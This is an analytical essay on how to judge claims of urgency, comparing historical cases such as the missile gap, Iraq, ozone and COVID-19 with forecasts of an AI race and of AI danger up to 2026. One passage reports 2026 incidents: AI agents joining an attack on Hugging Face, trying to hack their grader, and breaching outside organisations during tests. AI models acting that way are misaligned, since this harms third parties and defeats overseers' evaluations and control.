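The burden of proof should be heavier when the claimant gains from haste and other people would be harmed by a false alarm. A claimant can lighten it by accepting some of the risk. A company that wants to skip a test could accept full liability for any harm the test would have caught, even if that bankrupted it. Its assets wouldn't cover a catastrophe, but the liability would discourage bluffing, and a refusal would suggest that the company was less confident that its system was safe than that its deadline was real. Campaigners for a slowdown have no comparable assets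 to risk, and they can't compensate patients who die waiting for treatments it delays. But they can say how long the slowdown should last, what researchers would do with the time, and what result would persuade them that they had been wrong.

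## Past claims of urgency in war, climate and public health

A senator who can't check a claim of urgency herself can look at how earlier ones turned out. For each, she can ask who made the claim, what deadline they gave, what evidence they had, what irreversible effects their haste had, and what people learned later. What people learned later shouldn't settle the other questions, because a claim can turn out false and still have been reasonable at the time.

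### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible. Szilárd feared that Germany would build one first, though he couldn't say when. German chemists had split the uranium atom the previous December, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilárd was a Jewish refugee who had kept his own idea for a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years, so self-interest doesn't explain his alarm.

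Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. *Are you really in a race?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that draws on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, explains why Germany made no comparable effort. In 1942 armaments minister Albert Speer and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and labour, and its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

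The Americans learned about Germany's work on an atomic bomb through the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, questioning physicists and seizing their papers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the files of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The following April, the mission found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

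The essay is right about the facts when it calls the race for the atomic bomb a mistake, but it is harsh on the decision, because nobody in Washington could see German plans in 1941. The German estimate that a bomb would take three or four years was also about right, since the Americans took a little under four. Losing to Hitler would have been a catastrophe, and a research project can be stopped at any time, so the waiting rule favours starting.

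The fear of a German bomb no longer justified continuing the Manhattan Project after Strasbourg, where documents captured in late 1944 indicated that Germany did not have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to race against. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the weapon on Japan, which had no serious bomb programme. One essay's guess, which can't be tested, is that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The knowledge of how to build them could not be taken back.

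### Bombers, missiles and the "window of vulnerability"

During the Cold War, American officials overestimated Soviet forces several times. Between 1954 and 1957, intelligence analysts credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

Fears of a "missile gap" followed. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a committee that Eisenhower had appointed delivered the Gaither report. It warned that by 1959 Soviet intercontinental missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and called the next two years critical. By the summer of 1958, according to Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps by 1959.

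The evidence for a missile gap was thin. The Soviet Union had tested a missile successfully, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". Analysts estimated how many missiles those factories could build and treated that number as a forecast of how many they would build. The US Air Force, which would operate most new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

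American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg puts the number at four missiles, all at a single site, against about 40 American ones. Khrushchev had passed up a crash programme in the only years when it could have given him a disarming first strike. This evidence undermined both the earlier count and the belief that he was preparing for such a strike.

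Washington had meanwhile committed to a large missile force. The essay estimates that the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of these missiles by about five years. Five years is probably too high for development, because Eisenhower had already made the missile programme a top national priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither report. The essay is more persuasive about how the scare ended. In October 1961, just after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the Soviet Union was behind. The speech, which Khrushchev's government took as a deliberate humiliation, may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

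In the 1970s the Soviet Union began putting several separately aimed warheads on each of its land-based missiles, adding about 500 warheads a year. A group of experts and politicians, many of them linked to a lobby called the Committee on the Present Danger, believed it was preparing for a first strike. So did Team B, a panel of outsiders formed in 1976 to reassess the intelligence. They warned of a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to hit American silos, until new American missiles arrived in the mid-to-late 1980s. A common claim was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles with 210 of its own 1,400. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* reported that Henry Kissinger forecast five to seven perilous years.

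Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked these claims against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official who kept records of the missile programmes. The claims depended on missile accuracy, measured as the radius within which half the warheads land. American intelligence put that radius at 220 to 280 metres for the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977. Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres, based on their own flight tests.

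That difference is enough to change the conclusion. In 1981 American intelligence estimated that two Soviet warheads aimed at each silo would destroy 75 to 80% of them. In the standard formula, the logarithm of a silo's chance of survival is inversely proportional to the square of the miss distance. So if the estimate assumed a miss distance of 250 metres and the real one was 400, the same attack would destroy only about 45%. The share destroyed in 1981 would have been lower still, because many Soviet missiles were of an older type that missed by 650 to 700 metres. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1988. Podvig calculates that it barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

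The records also contradict the claims about Soviet intentions. American analysts predicted in 1981 and 1982 that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 warheads on land-based missiles by 1988. Soviet plans from around 1970 set the number at 6,200 to 6,500 and kept it there through the 1980s. The Soviet Union spent heavily on helping missiles survive an attack and dropped a guided warhead that would have made a first strike easier. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account after the Cold War. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* cites a 1968 Defence Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Retired officers have reason to describe their old plans as defensive, so the documents are better evidence than the interviews.

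Critics had reason to doubt the alarm even without Soviet archives. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the country's submarines and bombers could still destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value after the loss of every American land-based missile. Even if the deadline was correct, the claim exaggerated the consequences of missing it. The alarm nevertheless helped win support for the MX missile, the Trident II missile and later the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for shooting down incoming missiles. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the MX in the existing silos that had been described as too vulnerable.

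### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 President Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, because it might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". That month American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claims. Much of the evidence was old, because United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. Some of the newer evidence came from a defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story about mobile biological laboratories.

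The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. By then the invasion had removed Iraq's government and started a war that would kill well over 100,000 civilians.

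Bush's officials could have seen at the time that inspections would fit within their own deadline. Suppose six more months of inspections had a 30% chance of showing that Iraq had no such weapons, and that invading by mistake would be as bad as leaving a real arsenal in place. By the waiting rule, invading at once was then justified only if the window for acting had more than a 9% chance of closing each month, which would leave less than about 11 months on average. The agencies expected a nuclear weapon to be years away unless Iraq bought the material. The planners had created the pressing March deadline themselves by sending a large army to the Gulf, which they didn't want to keep waiting into the summer heat.

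### Climate emergencies and fixed dates

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, most often by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It could work within a year or two, while cutting emissions takes decades to slow warming noticeably. This speed is the basis of the emergency argument that no other response would be fast enough if the climate were about to pass a tipping point, beyond which a system such as an ice sheet shifts into a new state.

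Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, reply that climate engineering could help in a climate emergency only if people could see the tipping point coming, act faster than the system changes, and reverse the change. They doubt that all three conditions hold for any of the likely candidates for a tipping point.

Ice sheets, ocean currents and large forests respond slowly, so when warming is rapid, the statistical warning signs that sometimes precede tipping may not appear in time. The original state may already be unstable by the time anyone notices. Restoring it might require cooling the planet well below its earlier temperature, and even that might fail. Sillmann and colleagues cite evidence that warmer seas had already tipped the West Antarctic ice sheet in the 20 years before their paper. Nobody declared an emergency. Reflecting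 sunlight probably couldn't stop the ice from flowing into the sea.

A monsoon can shift quickly enough to look like an emergency, but the shift is regional. Cooling the whole planet in response would change rainfall unevenly and might make the problem worse. To decide how much cooling was needed, scientists would also have to use the same climate models that had failed to predict the shift.

Governments could avoid relying on late warnings by deploying climate engineering before any warning appears. *Climate engineering reconsidered* acknowledges a case for this, but adds that it would create new dangers that the reduction in climate risk might not justify. Early deployment would also not be a response to an emergency, so its supporters would have to defend it like any other policy.

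Sillmann and colleagues add that declaring an emergency requires someone to decide that the facts justify suspending ordinary politics, and whoever has that authority can use it for other purposes. Their reply doesn't rule out research, or a slow, planned deployment while countries cut emissions. It shows that a claim of urgency can be right about a danger, even an irreversible one, and still fail because the proposed action is the wrong response to it.

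Climate campaigners have also announced deadlines. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and activists turned this into "12 years to save the planet". In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues urged the panel to openly challenge the deadline's credibility.

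The year 2030 is a milestone toward a chosen target, and the climate doesn't break on that date. Every ton of carbon dioxide does some harm, whether it is emitted before or after 2030. Under the waiting rule, delay does steady and possibly very large harm, but the chance to act doesn't end in 2030. A false deadline can also do harm. If it passes without a visible catastrophe, people may ignore the next warning. Those who still believe in the deadline may demand desperate measures. Green Left's *Restoring a safe climate* complains that climate activists' ultimatums have already had this effect, because the "climate emergency" now serves to justify research into geoengineering.

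### Ozone and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. When they signed, an aircraft expedition was still gathering the measurements that would link the Antarctic thinning to chlorine.

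The case for not waiting depended on how long CFCs last. The two most common CFCs disappear from the atmosphere at roughly 2% and 1% a year, the same rates as the pollutants in Pindyck's example, so every year of extra production would do damage for generations. If the chemists were wrong, cutting production would do only modest harm, because manufacturers could go back to CFCs. The treaty also required a scientific review at least every four years, and governments used the early reviews to replace the halving with a complete phase-out.

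In a 2009 simulation led by Paul Newman of NASA, CFC production growing by 3% a year destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level at about that time. Achieving this did not require countries to skip deliberation. Negotiators took nine months over the Montreal Protocol, 13 years after the first warning, and they examined the evidence before acting, although the proof was still incomplete.

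In March 2020 there was much less time. Hospitals in northern Italy were already full, and in many places deaths from COVID-19 were doubling about every three days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by five. Epidemiologists who urged governments to restrict contact within days could cite the growth rate and Italy's recent experience.

In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how many deaths earlier action would have prevented. They fitted a model of the epidemic to case and death counts from American counties, including the fall in transmission after 15 March, and then reran it with the same fall a week earlier. In that simulation, about 36,000 fewer people died by 3 May, a reduction equal to 55% of the reported deaths. When the fall came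 two weeks earlier, about 54,000 fewer people died. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved deaths in England's first wave.

These models assume that people would have obeyed just as readily a week earlier, before the deaths that frightened them. Some of the people saved by 3 May might still have died later in the year, but postponing infections helped a lot because better treatments arrived in the summer and vaccines in December. The restrictions were mostly reversible, but pupils couldn't get back lost schooling and some businesses never reopened. The estimates support acting in mid-March but not every later extension, which governments had time to debate.

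### How often states face real windows

Political scientists use "window" for a period when a state has a reason to act now because its strength is about to decline relative to a rival's. Richard Ned Lebow had found in earlier research that fear of decline played a major part in several international crises. In his article *Windows of opportunity* (1984), he was sceptical that a passing military advantage is enough to make a state attack.

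Stephen Van Evera thinks windows are more dangerous than Lebow does, but he writes in *Causes of War* that they "have been far more common in the minds of leaders than in reality". He lists ten windows that were imaginary or too small to make using force worthwhile, including Germany's in 1914 and the Confederacy's in 1861. He contrasts these with three preventive wars that succeeded: Japan's against Russia in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American war against Iraq in 1991.

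Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 shows that a correct deadline isn't enough to justify cutting deliberation short. Under an American embargo, Japan would run out of oil within two years. Its planners expected their navy to fall from seven-tenths of the American navy's strength in late 1941 to three-tenths in 1944. They were right that their position was getting worse, and in early September the leaders set 10 October as the deadline for deciding on war. On 23 October the army chief of staff objected to further analysis, saying, "We can't devote four or five days to study." A week later two ministers asked for one more day. Van Evera finds that in all these meetings the leaders apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win against a country with ten times its industrial power.

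President Kennedy's advisers faced a shorter deadline in October 1962, when they learned that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. For the first three days most of them favoured an air attack. The naval quarantine that Kennedy adopted took shape only on the fourth day. The formula that ended the crisis, an American pledge not to invade Cuba, began to look promising to them on 26 October, 12 days into the crisis by Van Evera's count. Robert Kennedy later wrote that decisions made on the first day might have been quite different and far riskier. Keeping the discovery secret for a week gave the advisers time that a public alarm would have taken away.

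### Why famous cases give no error rate

Ten of Van Evera's 13 windows, or 77%, were false or too small, but that doesn't mean 77% of closing-window claims are mistaken. He didn't try to measure how often windows occur and lead to war, because that would take a massive effort to collect data on their size throughout history. His 13 cases are also all wars, so they leave out governments that believed in a window and waited. For example, American officials thought they had a fading advantage over the Soviet Union between 1952 and 1954, and Eisenhower briefly considered starting a war while it lasted, but he didn't start one.

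Disasters are also easier to remember than good decisions. Suppose half of 100 urgent claims are sound. If half of the false ones end in a famous fiasco and one in ten of the sound ones becomes famous, the history books will contain 25 false claims and five sound ones. A reader would conclude that 83% of such claims are false, rather than 50%. Many Americans have heard of the 1976 swine flu programme, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, but few remember outbreaks that officials stopped in time.

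A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm. New Zealand locked down in March 2020 before anyone there had died of COVID-19, and it recorded only about 25 deaths that year. Somebody who saw only the death toll might think the country had panicked over nothing. The same problem affects warnings about the ozone layer, because the predicted collapse was averted. Other claims of urgency cannot be settled even in hindsight. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nobody can say how many further attacks, if any, that speed prevented.

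Historians can sometimes tell a false alarm from a successful warning by finding out what the rival was doing before anyone responded. German leaders gave up on a bomb without knowing about the Manhattan Project, so American haste can't have deterred them. The Soviet plan to level off at about 6,500 warheads predates the American alarm, and Podvig concludes that internal limits, not necessarily arms control treaties, held the programme back. This is good evidence that neither window existed, but it took more than 25 years and archival research to obtain, so the senator can't expect to have such evidence when she votes.

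Missed deadlines are the hardest to count because often nobody warned of them in time. *Are you really in a race?* notes that American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

### What separated the sound claims from the unsound ones

These cases can't show how often claims of urgency are sound, but the sound claims differed from the false ones in several ways that people could have checked at the time.

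| Claim | Basis for the deadline | What could check it | Could people undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Known physics, guesses about German plans | Captured papers, from late 1944 | They could stop work but not forget the method |
| Missile gap | What Soviet factories could build | Satellite photographs, from 1960 | In principle; the missile force stayed |
| Window of vulnerability | Assumed accuracy of Soviet missiles | Soviet records, decades later | Partly |
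| Iraq | Old intelligence and a few informants | Inspections already under way | No |
| Ozone | Known chemistry, measured losses | Measurements, within months | Mostly, at each review |
| COVID-19 | Measured growth in deaths | New figures every day | Mostly, but not lost schooling |

The deadlines that turned out to be right came from processes with measurable rates, such as the doubling of a virus or the decay of a gas, which continue whatever anyone intends. In the other four cases, the deadline depended on what a secretive rival had decided to do, and in both missile scares analysts assumed the rival was doing as much as it could. Khrushchev's factories could probably have built hundreds of missiles, but he chose not to, and analysts could not have learned that from estimates of factory capacity.

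Whether critics could check the claims mattered more than the expertise of the people making them. The Gaither committee and Team B included distinguished specialists, and so did the groups that warned about ozone and COVID-19. But anyone could follow the death counts from Italy, and chemists who doubted Molina and Rowland could repeat the calculations or measure the chlorine. The missile estimates were secret, so most people who doubted them couldn't check them. According to the essay, the RAND analysts of the 1950s felt they knew more about the danger than Congress, the public or even the president.

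The essay ends by warning that well-meaning people may come to believe in an "AGI gap" with China and sprint to close it, as Szilárd and Ellsberg did with the gaps they believed in. It recommends first making sure that there is a race. The missile gap suggests that checking can take few resources relative to the stakes, since a few satellites settled a question that had caused four years of alarm.

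Checking takes time, though, and a claim about a rival can be true even if it is hard to check. Szilárd had weak evidence about German intentions but was still right to raise the alarm, because the physics was sound, the possible loss was immense and research committed the government to very little. The Bush administration had more evidence than Szilárd, had inspectors in Iraq and could have waited a few months, yet it chose to invade, the only wholly irreversible action in the table.

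## Past claims of urgency about AI

Claims of urgency about AI are too recent to check against a rival's archives, as Podvig did with the Soviet missile records. But people have been making them since 2017, and some of their deadlines have passed. Many of the claims combine a forecast of capability (what AI systems will be able to do, or which country will have the best ones) with a forecast of consequences, such as a military defeat or a disaster. The two forecasts need separate scores, because a claimant can be right about the systems and wrong about their consequences.

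### Warnings that China would win

In July 2017 China's government published a national plan for AI. That November Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that under the plan's timetable China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He wanted the US government to fund more basic research and admit more foreign scientists.

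Chinese models still trailed American ones at the end of 2025, so the first two dates were wrong. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presents the 2025 date as Schmidt's forecast, but he was describing China's plan. He estimated that the American lead would last five more years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly". The five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, with the United States clearly ahead. In the four years since, China has narrowed the gap but hasn't closed it.

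Schmidt also made the plan sound more ambitious than it was. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aims for some Chinese technologies to be world-leading by 2025, and for China to become the main centre of AI innovation only by 2030. A month after his speech, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced it would lead the world by 2025. The deadline had moved five years earlier without any new evidence. In any case, a plan mainly shows what a government wants, and many such plans fail.

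Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it. *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and Work, introduced the commission's final report in 2021. It borrowed a general argument from Henry Kissinger that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. "America's room for maneuver is shrinking," Schmidt and Work wrote. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and said that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. The letter doesn't define "AI-ready", so readers can't use it to judge whether the deadline was met.

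Congress took 17 months to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for chip factories. China did not take the lead in AI in that time, so Congress evidently had more than 17 months to act. The delay may still have done harm that isn't visible yet, because chip factories take years to build.

The most extreme claim came in October 2021 from Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer. He told the Financial Times that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that the contest was "already over". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) also reported the claim. Chaillan softened it after the Army's chief information officer disputed it. According to The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*, he wrote days later, "I never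 said we lost the AI war", and said that America would lose if it didn't wake up.

The original claim looks badly wrong, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released 17 months later, had no Chinese equal for over a year. However, Chaillan was talking mainly about military technology, which public benchmarks don't measure. The original claim also gave no reason to hurry, since hurrying can't win a race that is already over. The revised claim does support haste, but it doesn't include a date.

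In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner was far more specific. He expected artificial general intelligence by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, and argued that a lead of a few months could then be militarily decisive. He also said China could compete by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing the algorithms from American laboratories. He therefore wanted the laboratories to tighten their security "very soon".

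The dates he gave haven't arrived, but some of his intermediate predictions can be checked. He thought that electricity and construction, not chips, would limit the largest training clusters, and that China had a reasonable chance of making good enough chips in large numbers within a few years. Two years later, Chinese laboratories have plenty of electricity but are short of chips. He may still be right about the late 2020s, but so far American chip controls have been a bigger obstacle than he expected.

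In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek said it had cost less than $6 million to train. The investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*), and President Trump called it "a wake-up call" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to scrap Biden's AI safety rules, because China imposed nothing similar, but Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations of its own.

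None of these people gave a date or said which decision couldn't wait. Andreessen's Sputnik analogy is also less encouraging than he probably intended, because alarm over Sputnik fed the fear of a missile gap that didn't exist.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. Later measurements of China's lag support his judgment. He also wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China might take a commanding lead if it could get the chips, so he called for stricter export controls, including a ban on a chip that Nvidia could still sell there.

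Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and complained about state regulations and Beijing's energy subsidies. Later that day he backed away from this warning in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he said Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips. Nvidia could be ahead in chips while the United States lost the wider race, but no result could have proved all three remarks wrong.

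Two months later, Chinese executives were much less confident of a Chinese victory than Huang had been. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic and thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Both spoke in a week when Chinese AI companies were raising over a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock market, so caution had no obvious commercial benefit.

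Lin's estimate gives a closing rate for the waiting rule. A 20% chance spread evenly over three years is about 0.6% a month, and over five years it is less than 0.4%. If three months of deliberation have a 10% chance of exposing a mistake, the higher rate justifies skipping them only if the mistake would do less than about a sixth as much harm as losing the lead. Even if Yao meant that China had an even chance of taking the lead within four years, the rate would be only about 1.4% a month. An American slowdown could raise these rates. Few legislators who say there is no time for hearings have any rate in mind.

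### Warnings that AI would become dangerous

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its thousands of signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory announced a pause, although Sam Altman said the next month that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

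The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems warned that developers couldn't reliably control their own systems. It didn't say when this would do serious harm, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't refute it. A fairer test of its urgency is whether a six-month pause would have been useful. Dario Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, and compares experimenting on them to studying human psychology in bacteria.

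This is a good objection to pausing to experiment on the models, but the letter called for laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. That work doesn't require a dangerous model. Amodei was still asking for some of it in 2026, when he proposed putting outside evaluators inside every laboratory.

In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who advised the British prime minister on AI, was calling for global regulation. He said in a television interview that the models he expected in two years could pose threats that might kill many people. Newspapers reported this as a forecast that AI could kill people within two years, and Clifford objected that the headlines didn't reflect his views.

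By June 2025 no known attack of that kind had happened. Clifford's forecast, however, was about the models' abilities. During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their best models would help people without expertise to make biological weapons. That does not show that the models could do so, but it is close to what he described.

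The incidents of 2026 resemble what these warnings described. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader", the program scoring them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

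People who warned in 2023 that developers would lose control of some systems can fairly cite this incident as evidence. It supports their view of how AI systems might behave more than their view of how much harm will follow, since the attack did little damage. Amodei's forecast of a catastrophe also assumes that later agents will be far more capable and no better behaved, and the incident is evidence only about behaviour.

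### AI 2027 and its grading

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In 2027 its AI systems take over programming and then research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is useful even when each is unlikely.

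The story was detailed enough for the AI Futures Project to grade its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each numerical prediction for 2025 with what happened and calculates how fast reality was moving relative to the story. The predicted rise in the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

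Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The published overall figure has since been revised to about 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found that the story's predictions for August 2025 came true that September.

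One score depended on which version of the forecast was used. METR measures the length of programming tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. On this measure, progress matched a central forecast from the authors' April 2025 model almost exactly, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. But the graph they had published alongside the story contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace it showed.

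A slower pace moves the deadline less than it might seem. In the story, AI starts to take over programming 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, that becomes 32 months, or around the end of 2027. At 75%, it becomes about August 2027. The end of the takeoff moves further, to the middle of 2029 at 65% or the end of 2028 at 75%. The writers' own estimate at 65%, which allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, was a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

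People who wanted a year to deliberate have therefore benefited a good deal from the error, but three months were available on either schedule. The grading also covers none of the story's forecasts of consequences, because its frightening events all happen after 2025.

### How the claims turned out

The table scores each claim by what has happened up to October 2026.

| Date | Claimant | Stated deadline | Requested action | Outcome |
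|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Eric Schmidt, describing China's plan | China level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 | Fund basic research, admit foreign talent | Not borne out for 2020 and 2025; 2030 unresolved |
| Nov 2017 | Eric Schmidt, own estimate | US lead lasts five years, then China catches up fast | The same | Lead borne out; fast catching up not borne out so far |
| Mar 2021 | National security commission | Agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | Billions for research and chip factories | Too vague to score |
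| Oct 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan | Already over | Put technical experts in charge of Pentagon IT | Not borne out; he withdrew it |
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | None | Pause training for six months | Too vague to score |
| Jun 2023 | Matt Clifford | Two years | Global regulation | Partly borne out on capability; no mass deaths |
| Jun 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | General AI by 2027 | Secure the laboratories, keep a long lead | Unresolved |
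| Jan 2025 | Marc Andreessen, Donald Trump | None | Compete harder | Too vague to score |
| Jan 2025 | Dario Amodei | 2026 to 2027 | Tighter chip controls | Unresolved; his estimate of China's lag borne out |
| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | Takeoff during 2027 | None in the story | 65 to 75% of the predicted pace; takeoff unresolved |
| Nov 2025 | Jensen Huang | None | Fewer state rules, cheaper energy | Too vague to score |

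Schmidt's false dates did little harm, because funding research and admitting talented scientists would have been reasonable without any race.

### Forecasters and capabilities

Urgent claims usually compete with calmer expert forecasts, but experts have also been wrong. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute judged in 2026, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

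Forecasts over shorter periods have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents to a survey at the end of 2024 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A forecaster writing for Planned Obsolescence found the same pattern in her own answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. OpenAI later found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, which may explain part of the shortfall.

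These results are compatible because people forecasting in 2022 hadn't yet seen ChatGPT, while those forecasting at the end of 2024 had watched two years of rapid progress and expected more of it. The long-range errors matter more for claims about technical thresholds, because a legislator who relies on the median expert's forecast may expect a dangerous capability later than it arrives.

Past claims by critics of urgency can also be checked against later results. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed Aschenbrenner's dates on the grounds that language models can't reason. One of his main pieces of evidence was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the organisation that runs the test verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

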